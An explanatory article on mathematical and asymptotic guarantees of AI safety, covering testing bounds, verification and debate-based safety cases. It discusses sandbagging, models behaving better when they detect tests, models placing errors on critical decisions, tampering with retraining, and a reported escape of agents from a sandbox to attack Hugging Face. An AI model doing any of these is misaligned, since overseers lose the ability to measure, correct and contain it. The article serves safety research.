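# Provable and asymptotic guarantees of AI safety

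## What would it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

A guarantee of AI safety is a mathematical theorem that an AI system meets a stated safety requirement, given stated assumptions. Developers judge today's systems mainly by testing, in which they give a model many questions or tasks and count the harmful results. Some researchers also want proofs. Few expect a proof without assumptions, and most look for theorems of the form "if these conditions hold, harm of this kind happens at most this often". Many would settle for an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only once some resource, such as data, computing power or training time, is large enough.

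The aim of proving that a system is safe predates today's AI systems. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces program verification, the practice of proving that software behaves as its designers intended, to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, supplied axioms and rules of inference for proving facts about programs. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can infer from samples, contributed guarantees that a learned rule is "probably approximately correct", which leave room for error. By the 1990s, a few computer scientists wanted proofs about agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf.

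### The parts of a guarantee

An early example comes from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which imagines a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that had no backup. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni let the user specify a condition that the agent must never break, which they called a *dont-disturb* constraint. For the disk, the condition $C(f)$ is that the file $f$ either exists or has a copy on tape. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world before the agent starts and $W_j$ its state after step $j$. A plan satisfies the constraint if every file that meets the condition in $W_0$ also meets it in every later $W_j$.

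The agent's planner enforces this by checking each effect of an action against the constraint before adding the action to a plan. Deleting paper.tex would break the condition unless the tape holds a copy, so the planner must either archive the file first or find another way to free space. If it can do neither, the agent refuses the request. Every step in a finished plan has passed this check, so no finished plan breaks the condition, however long it is.

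Here the *system* is the planner. The *specification*, which states the safety requirement precisely enough to prove or refute, is the dont-disturb constraint. The *theorem* is that every plan the planner produces satisfies the constraint, and the *permitted chance of failure* is zero. The *assumptions* were standard in planning research at the time: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing except the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects the planner predicts.

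Change any of these and the result is a different guarantee, sometimes a much poorer one.

The theorem covers plans but not the operating system that carries them out, where a bug in the delete command might remove a neighbouring file. If a language model replaces the planner and writes its own commands, the theorem does not apply to it unless those commands must still pass the same check before they reach the disk.

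The specification is easier to get wrong than it looks, because the condition concerns only whether a file exists. An agent could free disk space by replacing every document with an empty file of the same name, which would satisfy the constraint while destroying the documents' contents. An agent that does nothing also satisfies it, so safety in this sense doesn't imply usefulness. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, *restore*, which has to hold only at the end of the plan and yields to the user's orders. A file may therefore disappear partway through the plan, and it may stay missing if the agent can't carry out the order otherwise.

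A safety proof also depends on its assumptions. If the agent's records wrongly list paper.tex as archived, the agent will delete the last copy. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't protect the file because it assumes the records are correct. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act under contracts, gives an everyday example of the same problem: a record of a payment within budget does not establish that the service charged no further fees.

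One way to deal with a doubtful assumption is to count the chance that it is wrong as part of the permitted chance of failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate this for a proof that rests on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, we should have confidence of at least $(1-\delta)^n$ that a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world. With $\delta$ at one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% for a plan of 100 steps and 37% for a plan of 1,000, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

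### What tests can establish

Safety requirements tend to be claims that a system will never do a certain harmful thing, whatever its input and however many steps it runs. One harmful run refutes such a claim. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, stress that no finite list of harmless runs can establish it unless the list is complete. A machine with $n$ bits of memory can be in as many as $2^n$ states, so a complete list is infeasible in practice. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

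A proof covers every run without checking each one, usually by means of an invariant. An invariant is a property that holds in every starting state, is preserved by every step of the program, and rules out the harm. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or step, but together they cover runs of any length. One such invariant for the disk agent is that every file that met the condition at the start still meets it.

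Tests can support a statistical upper bound on a system's failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore state 3 in 10,000 as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this shortcut, 3 divided by the number of tests, the rule of three. With a million uses a day, the bound still allows about 300 failures a day. To lower it to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

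The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but low rates are easy to miss in testing. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that fails once in 10,000 uses (100 failures a day in the example) would complete 10,000 tests without a failure 36.8% of the time. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would do so 90.5% of the time. Typical evaluations are smaller than this and real use is larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

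It also matters whether the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce prompts in families, from a template or by paraphrase, and a model that handles one member of a family well tends to handle the others well too. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 10,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. The 300 failures a day then become roughly 1,000.

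All of this assumes that real use resembles the tests. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use, and it can make the bound worthless. Kaur considers a system that fails only on a kind of input that is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all of real use. The tests find no failures, but the system fails nearly always in use. Deploying a system can itself cause distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a safety driver intervening. If other drivers learn that such cars give way and start to drive more aggressively around them, the car will face different conditions from those in which it drove the million miles.

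Tests are still valuable, as Kaur argues. For a harm that a bad model would commit once in 100 prompts, 299 clean tests are enough to keep the chance of passing such a model below 5%. Jones and colleagues have also shown that developers can extrapolate somewhat beyond what they observe. They estimated how likely each test query was to draw out dangerous information, fitted a curve to the most successful queries, and used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. Of these misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts help a developer decide what to fix, but they do not bound the worst case, and they too assume that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones.

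A proof of safety also depends on an accurate description of the system and its environment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment through its package registry and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Kang and Kim, the environment had been tested as if the registry were only a channel for fetching software packages, but an agent could also make the registry send requests of its own. A proof that relied on the same description would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

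### Kinds of guarantee

The disk agent's guarantee is certain, meaning that it permits no failures while its assumptions hold, whereas a probabilistic guarantee permits some. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their specification is an oracle, such as a trained classifier or a human moderator, that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. They sample answers and compute an interval for the chance of harm at 99% confidence, which means there is at most a 1% chance that an unlucky sample produces an interval that misses the true value. This 1% is separate from the chance of a harmful answer, which the interval bounds.

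Nazeri and colleagues can remove the 1% for a lower bound. They search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true chance of harm cannot be below this total. The bound is *sound*, meaning that it holds with certainty rather than just with high confidence, but it proves only that the model is at least this dangerous. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which has to account for all the answers the search did not reach.

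Other guarantees concern degrees of belief. A *Bayesian posterior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to rival hypotheses after updating their starting probabilities on the data. For example, two hypotheses from Kaur's paper are that a model does harm on one prompt in 1,000 and that it does harm on one in 2,000. Suppose someone who finds these equally likely runs 520 prompts and sees no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one, so the probability of the worse hypothesis falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the true rate is one in 100, updating will never assign it any probability, because it was not among the hypotheses.

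A guarantee may also concern the average case or the worst case. An average-case guarantee limits the *error rate* $\varepsilon$, the fraction of cases in which the system may fail, over some typical run of cases. A worst-case guarantee covers every case, including the ones an attacker would pick. An $\varepsilon$ of one in 1,000 is tolerable for a disk agent if all the files matter about equally, but not if one of them is the only copy of a hospital's records, because the bound allows the failure to fall on that file. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) follows the researcher Paul Christiano in separating low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot do great damage, from high-stakes settings, where one can. Average-case guarantees are really useful only in low-stakes settings.

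*Regret*, a common measure for such settings, is the total value that a learner loses compared with a chosen standard, such as the best available policy. If the best policy would have freed 1,000 gigabytes over a year and the agent freed 950, its regret is 50 gigabytes. For a system that developers keep retraining while it is in use, Buhl and colleagues cite a bound on regret relative to an aligned system, under which the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. The bound requires a perfect training objective. It also depends on how much value a single decision can lose and how long the developers wait before retraining, so it is useful only where both are small.

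Finally, guarantees differ in whether they hold at a definite time. Suppose an automated tester tries inputs to the disk agent one after another. If it would eventually reach every input, its guarantee is asymptotic: it will find any flaw, but with no stated time limit. If its designers can also prove that at most 2% of the inputs remain untried after 100 hours, they have a *finite-time bound*, and a developer can decide whether 2% is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of verification from 0 to 10, with eventual coverage at level 6 and coverage with a known remainder at level 8. Sound bounds on the probability of failure, including full proofs, start at level 9. They regard only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees, although their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" includes asymptotic ones.

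### Proofs and partly formal arguments

In a full proof, every step from the assumptions to the conclusion follows by logic, and a computer can check it. Very little of the safety argument for a real AI system is like this, since someone must still argue that the assumptions are true of that system. The whole argument is usually presented as a *safety case*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, either training or use. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), claims in AI safety cases have to be conditional, unlike those in conventional engineering.

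The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how a theorem can form part of such an argument. In it, an AI research assistant learns honesty by debating another AI system in front of a human judge. The developer must defend four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ during use; and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. Mathematicians can hope to prove the second claim, given assumptions about the human judges, among other things. The first claim requires experiments because it is about a particular model, and the fourth depends on what the assistant has access to. Buhl and colleagues do not think that a developer could make a strong case of this kind yet. One reason is that nobody knows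 how to show that a model hasn't held back during training, avoiding well-rewarded behaviour so that training does not reinforce it.

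## What is an asymptotic guarantee?

In mathematics, an asymptotic statement describes how one quantity behaves as another grows without limit. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team defined an *asymptotic guarantee* as a proof that a process will meet some specification if developers give it "enough resources". The process might be a way of training a model to be honest, and the resources might be better human data, longer training or a larger neural network.

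To put this formally, let $M_r$ be the system that the process produces with an amount $r$ of some resource, and let $\text{err}(M_r)$ be the fraction of cases in which that system violates the specification. Under the guarantee's assumptions,

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists R \;\; \forall r \ge R: \;\; \text{err}(M_r) \le \varepsilon.$$

Under an asymptotic guarantee, for any error rate $\varepsilon$ above zero that a developer will tolerate, there is an amount $R$ of the resource beyond which the system stays within that rate. A weaker version holds for only one fixed $\varepsilon$, such as one in 10,000. Because training involves chance, a full statement would usually add that this holds with high probability.

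Because $R$ comes after $\varepsilon$ in the formula, it can depend on $\varepsilon$, and a smaller error rate usually needs more of the resource. In the opposite order, the formula would mean that some finite amount of the resource removes every error. $R$ may also depend on things the developer doesn't know, such as which environment the system will meet. A theorem can give an $R$ for each environment without giving one that is large enough for all of them. In that case, the developer can't tell whether $r$ has passed the $R$ for the system's environment. A finite-time bound avoids this problem by giving a limit on the error at each $r$.

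Other uses of the term leave out the growing resource. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a proof that some claim about a system holds if a process such as training "has converged". Buhl and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for any argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. Both definitions apply to a model that already exists, so nobody has to estimate $R$, but someone still has to show that training has converged. A score that has stopped rising is weak evidence of that, because the model may be stuck at a point better than those nearby but far from the best, or it may be deliberately performing below its ability.

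*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on safety methods that improve with computing power, therefore proposes that theorists should work out what a method does in the ideal limit, and experimenters should check whether learning has converged and whether the theorists' assumptions are reasonable.

An earlier use is in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA widened a part of the programme that had been about sound bounds to admit estimates "with merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided that they incorporate adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the system fail). Here the guarantee is that an estimated probability becomes correct in the limit, not that an AI system's behaviour does. Before the limit, the estimate can be too low, unlike a sound upper bound.

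*Asymptotic alignment* is a different idea with a similar name. Researchers use the term for methods that would keep working as systems become arbitrarily capable. An asymptotic guarantee can cover a system that is only slightly superhuman, such as the research assistant in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Even a guarantee for every level of capability might not give a usable method. If each new generation of systems needed ten times as many human judgements as the last, the theorem could hold for all of them, but the method would become impractical after a few generations.

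### Which resource grows

More data and more computing power lead to different limits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, which the system approaches as computing power, rather than data, increases. Suppose the dataset records ten runs of a new file-deletion routine, none of which lost a file, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The posterior then puts the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 12, or about 8%. If the true rate is 20%, ten clean runs would still happen about one time in nine. Unlimited computing power would bring the system's estimate to exactly 1 in 12, and only more runs would move it towards 20%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset holds enough information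 to reveal the relevant hazards.

More training time brings a system closer to whatever its training rewards, which may not be what the developers want. In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist and now at the alignment organisation Resolution, gave 80,000 Hours an example from Go. A program that trains only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving said the same happens with any judge of fixed strength. If a system is optimised against the judge for long enough, its score keeps improving while its true performance gets worse. A reader commenting on *The Sweet Lesson* cited experiments in which a larger reward model (the network that scores a system's answers during training) narrowed the gap between score and true performance.

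So a guarantee may require two resources to grow together. As an invented illustration, suppose that after $t$ units of training against a judge of quality $q$ the error is

$$\text{err}(t, q) = \frac{1}{t} + \frac{t}{q^2}.$$

The term $1/t$ represents what the system has not yet learned, and $t/q^2$ represents how far it has learned to exploit the judge. With $q$ fixed at 100, the error falls to 0.02 at $t = 100$, then rises back to about 0.1 by $t = 1{,}000$. If the judge improves in step with training, so that $q = t$, the error is $2/t$ and goes to zero. A theorem that assumes the judge improves in this way would not help a developer who kept training against the same judge.

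The size of the network limits which behaviours the system can learn. If the safe behaviour needs a larger network than the developer has, more data or training time will not produce it.

The quality of human input is the hardest resource to increase, and it has no natural unit, so it's hard to know when it is high enough. Quantity can make up for poor quality only if people's mistakes are independent. If each judge is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if all the judges share a misconception about a question, the majority will be wrong even with a thousand of them. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over training and worry about systematic ones.

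### How far away is the limit?

"The error goes to zero" is compatible with almost any speed. Take two upper bounds on the error after $n$ samples, $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\ln n$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Both go to zero. To bring $1/\sqrt{n}$ down to 0.001, a developer needs $n = 1{,}000^2$, or one million samples. To bring $1/\ln n$ down to 0.001, the developer needs $\ln n = 1{,}000$, so

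$$n = e^{1000} \approx 10^{434}.$$

If the error bound after $n$ samples is $1/\ln n$, it is still about 7% at a million samples and 3.6% at a trillion. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of samples, whereas halving a bound of $1/\sqrt{n}$ requires four times as many.

Constants matter as well. A bound of $1{,}000/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks at the same rate as $1/\sqrt{n}$ but needs a trillion samples to reach 0.001. These are upper bounds, so the real error may be much lower, but a developer who relies on the theorem can't count on that. A theorem with no rate gives even less assurance, because a system that failed in every case up to the $10^{434}$th sample and never afterwards would satisfy it.

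A system can also be dangerous on its way to a safe limit if its power to do damage grows faster than its error rate falls. Suppose each round of training halves the error rate but triples the average damage per error. The expected damage then rises by half each round. If the damage per error stops growing after ten rounds, the expected damage is about 58 times its starting level, and it takes six more rounds to fall back below that level. A developer who stopped training before then would have a more dangerous system than they started with, even though the error rate would go to zero if training continued.

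In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a predictor that reaches the exact minimum of the training objective matches the Bayesian posterior and is safe, given a condition on the guardrail that checks its outputs. Most of their safety argument is an attempt to show that training is unlikely to pass through dangerous predictors before it reaches that minimum. Agents that learn by trial and error have a more direct version of this problem, since they may have to try a disastrous action to find out that it is disastrous.

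Training may also never reach the limit. Irving hopes that training has a good region that a system will stay in once it is close enough, but thinks there may also be a bad region, from which a system would not reach the safe limit however long it trained. A capable agent might also interfere directly, and Buhl and colleagues note that developers may need evidence that their agent will not tamper with its own deployment, for example by disabling the retraining that keeps its error rate down.

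The limit also has to be safe. Irving said that some algorithms may behave badly at the limit in almost all cases, so that more training only makes things worse. Scalable oversight means methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided, and Irving added that nobody can yet prove that it works, even in a toy setting.

### The errors that remain

Any real system stops at a finite $r$, so some error rate remains. UK AISI's team expects guarantees from learning theory to take the form of a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the system makes a million decisions a day, about 100 of them go wrong.

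Retraining during use does not remove these errors if the training signal itself has an error rate. The regret bound that Buhl and colleagues cite for continual retraining assumes a perfect training objective. For an imperfect one, they suggest a bound on regret after $T$ decisions that grows in proportion to

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, $k$ is the number of decisions between retrainings, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate left after the original training. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per decision of $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon'$. The first term, which is due to slow retraining, shrinks as $T$ grows, while the second stays constant. The first term can take a long time to shrink. With $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.0001$, and ignoring constant factors, it remains the larger of the two until $T$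 reaches a trillion, which takes about 2,700 years at a million decisions a day.

The harm from the 100 daily errors depends on which decisions they affect. UK AISI's team points out that standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the same distribution as everything else. For safety, the worst case is a system advanced enough to control which decisions it gets wrong. Suppose that 10 of the million daily decisions are critical, such as whether to approve a change to the software that monitors the system. If errors fall at random, a critical decision goes wrong about once in 1,000 days. A system that could recognise the critical decisions could get all 10 wrong every day and still make only 100 errors in total. The error rate is the same in both cases, and random testing would rarely reveal the difference, because a sample of 10,000 decisions has less than a 10% chance of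 including a critical one.

Some remedies for random errors fail when a system chooses where to make its errors. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody acts on any single response. If each answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers would be wrong only about once in 100 billion questions. But if the system gives a wrong answer whenever it recognises a certain kind of question, all five answers will be wrong.

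Buhl and colleagues try to make their argument hold in the worst case. They assume that every error does as much damage as a hostile and highly competent system could make it do, and then ask how many errors a disaster would take. If sabotaging a research project takes at least $Z$ bad actions, the developer has to show that the agent cannot take that many before its environment is reset. A low average error rate is not enough to show this, because errors may be concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.0001, or one error per session on average, and that sabotage takes five. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of sessions contain five or more. If the agent instead makes five errors in every fifth session and none in the others, the average is the same, but 20% of sessions contain enough errors for sabotage. By Markov's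 inequality, 20% is the highest share possible at that average. To rule this out, a developer would need to bound the errors in each session, not only the average. Resetting the environment makes it harder for sessions to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes where the consequences are severe, so the errors left after training would mostly be harmless, but nobody has shown this. Open questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, include how to keep the error rate at $\varepsilon$ once a system is in use, how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases, and whether an adversary could exploit the leftover errors.

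A system might even do harm without making any errors, if the specification leaves it enough freedom. *Unexploitable search*, a post by UK AISI's alignment team, describes an AI adviser whose every suggestion about a series of experiments is sound, but which systematically leaves out things that the researchers have overlooked. Checking each suggestion separately wouldn't reveal the harm, because it comes from the pattern across them. The post proposes a training game that makes the system choose at random among equally good answers, so that it can't use the choice for an aim of its own.

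Training would enforce this through a game in which one player, Bob, secretly picks a test for harmful outputs, and another, Alice, then produces an output. Bob wins if the test flags Alice's output and he can produce one that scores about as well without being flagged. If every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well, and both players have unlimited computing power, at least half of Alice's outputs are good when both play their best. A reader objected that there was no obvious way to get from half the outputs being bad to almost none. The reply was that for some purposes it may be enough to stop bad outputs from working toward the same goal. If a plan needed 20 outputs with flaws that fit together, and each independently had a 50% chance of containing the right flaw, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts.

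## Why might a weak guarantee be better than none?

An asymptotic guarantee may not tell a developer when a system will become safe or in which situations it will make its last errors. Researchers who still want one argue mainly that the alternatives are worse. Developers have to decide whether to train a more capable system before they can observe it, relying mostly on tests of weaker systems.

### Tests on weaker models

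Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from about 2022, when he worked on Sparrow, a language model at DeepMind. The team had trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. They then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would readily write racist poems. Irving expects a larger jump when AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, and all the evidence so far comes from before that jump. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models generalise better. Irving accepted that they may, but he wouldn't rely on it.

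Developers may also have less room for error after such a jump. If training produces a weak model, they notice and try again, but they may be unable to take back control from a strong model with bad aims. Irving supposed, for illustration, that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. At that rate, a developer would get through five generations without an alignment failure only about one time in three.

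Testing has a further weakness if models can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which kind each one was. It measured their accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

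These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores do not show that a model would behave differently after recognising a test. The style of the transcripts also matters, because all the models judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by other companies' models.

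A model's activations may also differ between tests and real use even when its answers don't mention the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no suggestion that the questions might be a test. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the results would have been unreliable.

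Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 interactions it classifies as real use, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and misclassifies one test in ten as real use. It will misbehave in one test in 10,000. If it always classifies real use correctly, it will misbehave in one real interaction in 1,000, which is ten times as often. Running more tests will not correct the underestimate.

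*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a case in which a model's suspicion that it is being tested does less harm. Sometimes the task itself causes the suspicion, for example because the stakes are implausibly high. If real users set the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious in use, so the test still represents its behaviour. But many of the tasks that worry evaluators probably do not yet occur in real use.

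A theorem about what training converges to would reduce developers' dependence on testing but not end it. The theorem would hold even for models that recognise tests. To apply it, though, a developer still has to check that training has converged, and a model that recognises this check could distort the result.

### Between experiment and full verification

UK AISI's alignment team presents asymptotic guarantees as a middle option between experiments on current models, which it thinks "may be too weak" to establish enough safety, and full formal verification, which "may be too hard". Fully verifying a language model would require proving facts about billions of learned weights. An asymptotic guarantee can instead be a proof about the game the model plays in training, which assumes that the model ends up playing it well. This makes the proof easier, but the assumption may be false.

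A middle course would be useful, but that is not evidence that it exists. UK AISI concedes that, according to existing theory, debate and other oversight methods will not converge to approximate honesty.

An incomplete theory could still help developers choose between methods. AI companies already use models to help supervise the training of other models, and there are many ways they could do so. Irving hopes to identify obstacles that cause one such algorithm to fail while another succeeds, and to prove both results in a simplified setting. A company could then try the second algorithm on its own models. Proofs of failure may be especially useful, since more training cannot fix a method that is unsafe in the limit. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of Irving's October 2025 talk, adds that evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would matter for policy and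 deployment decisions.

### Safety that improves with computing power

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. In *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the alignment research group Timaeus, infers that safety methods should also improve with computing power. For example, a longer debate between AI assistants should give more confidence that the training encourages honesty. Hoogland also cites a guardrail proposed in 2025 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wrote of it that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers". A limit theorem is the natural way to support such a claim because it describes what a method approaches as computation increases.

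*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* draws a different conclusion from the same trend. It argues that safety researchers should work on problems that do not shrink as models become more capable, because ordinary progress will deal with those that do. This is compatible with Hoogland's position. He replies to such arguments that they concern which problems to choose, while his own concerns what the solutions should look like.

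A harder question for Hoogland is whether safety improves fast enough. As during training, a falling error rate is not enough if the power to do harm grows faster. Suppose a guardrail with computing power $C$ misses a fraction $1/\sqrt{C}$ of harmful actions, while the number of harmful actions that systems attempt grows in proportion to $C$. The number that get through is then proportional to

$$C \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}} = \sqrt{C}.$$

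With a hundred times the computing power, the guardrail's error rate falls to a tenth of its former level, but ten times as many harmful actions get past it.

### Assumptions that experiments can check

To prove a theorem, researchers must state its assumptions, which gives experimenters something definite to measure. This helps most with tasks that people can't judge. Nobody can directly test whether a method keeps a system honest on questions beyond human ability. But if a theorem shows that the method works on such questions whenever some condition holds, experimenters may be able to test that condition on easier questions.

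UK AISI lists several experiments of this sort. One would test stability, an assumption in some of its debate theory, by measuring how much small changes to the debaters' outputs affect the protocol. Another would look for exploration hacking, in which a model holds back during training. The experimenters would freeze one player in a debate and keep training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, though it is weaker evidence if the opponent might also be holding back.

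Experimenters can check only the assumptions that someone has noticed. Irving recalled that a major obstacle to debate was discovered in experiments at OpenAI, in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems. One debater could win with a long false argument whose flaw neither side could find. Theorists then found this easy to model, but they had learned from the experiment that their theory had to deal with it.

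### Proofs as a filter for automated research

AI systems can now produce research faster than people can judge it. A computer can check a formal proof, but the result of an experiment on a small model may not hold for a larger one. Irving therefore thinks that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. He founded Resolution in 2026 with Daniel Murfet and other researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, and the organisation relies heavily on this idea. Its launch announcement says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

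The filter has limits, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless theorem. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it describes current models as worse at this than the best human researchers. It also expects its theories and proofs to describe toy settings, so an experiment could always add to the confidence that a proof provides.

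Resolution, which launched as Sequent, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and its need for computing power. It describes its aim as "higher confidence" that superintelligent systems will be aligned, and it is pursuing this through a range of theoretical and experimental projects, all of which could fail. Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves. It then plans to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never strictly hold.

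Irving is modest about what theory can deliver. He expects superintelligence within two or three years, and told 80,000 Hours that "everything here is a bank shot". He is optimistic because researchers have tried so little. If alignment needed decades of deep mathematics, there would be no time, but researchers might make progress in six months or a year if the main thing missing is a good way to model systems that reason quickly from rules of thumb. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes, as complexity theorists do when they show that certain kinds of proof cannot settle whether P equals NP.

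### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have used asymptotic guarantees for decades. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor a large number $n$, the product of two secret primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that on a conventional computer, so cryptographers called the system "provably secure" for a sufficiently large $n$. In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that this security is conditional, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

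Rabin's theorem also doesn't establish how large $n$ has to be. Cryptographers choose a size by estimating how many operations the best known attack would take. The US standards agency NIST has long rated an $n$ of 1,024 bits at about 80 bits of security, meaning an attack would take around $2^{80}$ operations, and an $n$ of 2,048 bits at about 112. Doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits thus multiplies the number of operations by about $2^{32}$, or four billion.

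They also have to examine how much the proof itself loses. Suppose a proof shows how to turn any attack that takes $t$ operations into a factoring method that takes $2^{40}t$. If factoring takes $2^{112}$ operations, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least

$$t \ge \frac{2^{112}}{2^{40}} = 2^{72}$$

operations. An asymptotic statement hides this loss, since a constant factor makes no difference in the limit. A designer who wants a guarantee of $2^{112}$ has to use a longer key.

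Even if the key is suitable, an attacker may do something that the theorem doesn't cover. In Rabin's system, the sender squares the message, divides by $n$ and transmits the remainder, which the owner of the key decrypts by finding a square root. Ron Rivest noticed that an attacker could exploit an owner who agreed to decrypt chosen messages. If $n = 77$, for example, the attacker can square 10, which leaves a remainder of 23, and ask the owner to decrypt 23. The owner could answer with any of its four square roots, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the answer is 32, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Half of the possible answers reveal the factors in this way. The attack didn't contradict Rabin's theorem, whose definition of an attacker was too narrow to include it.

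The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) take cryptography as their model for AI safety. They include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. In their account, designers patched encryption schemes after each successful attack until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met those definitions under explicit assumptions. Some of those methods have withstood decades of attack.

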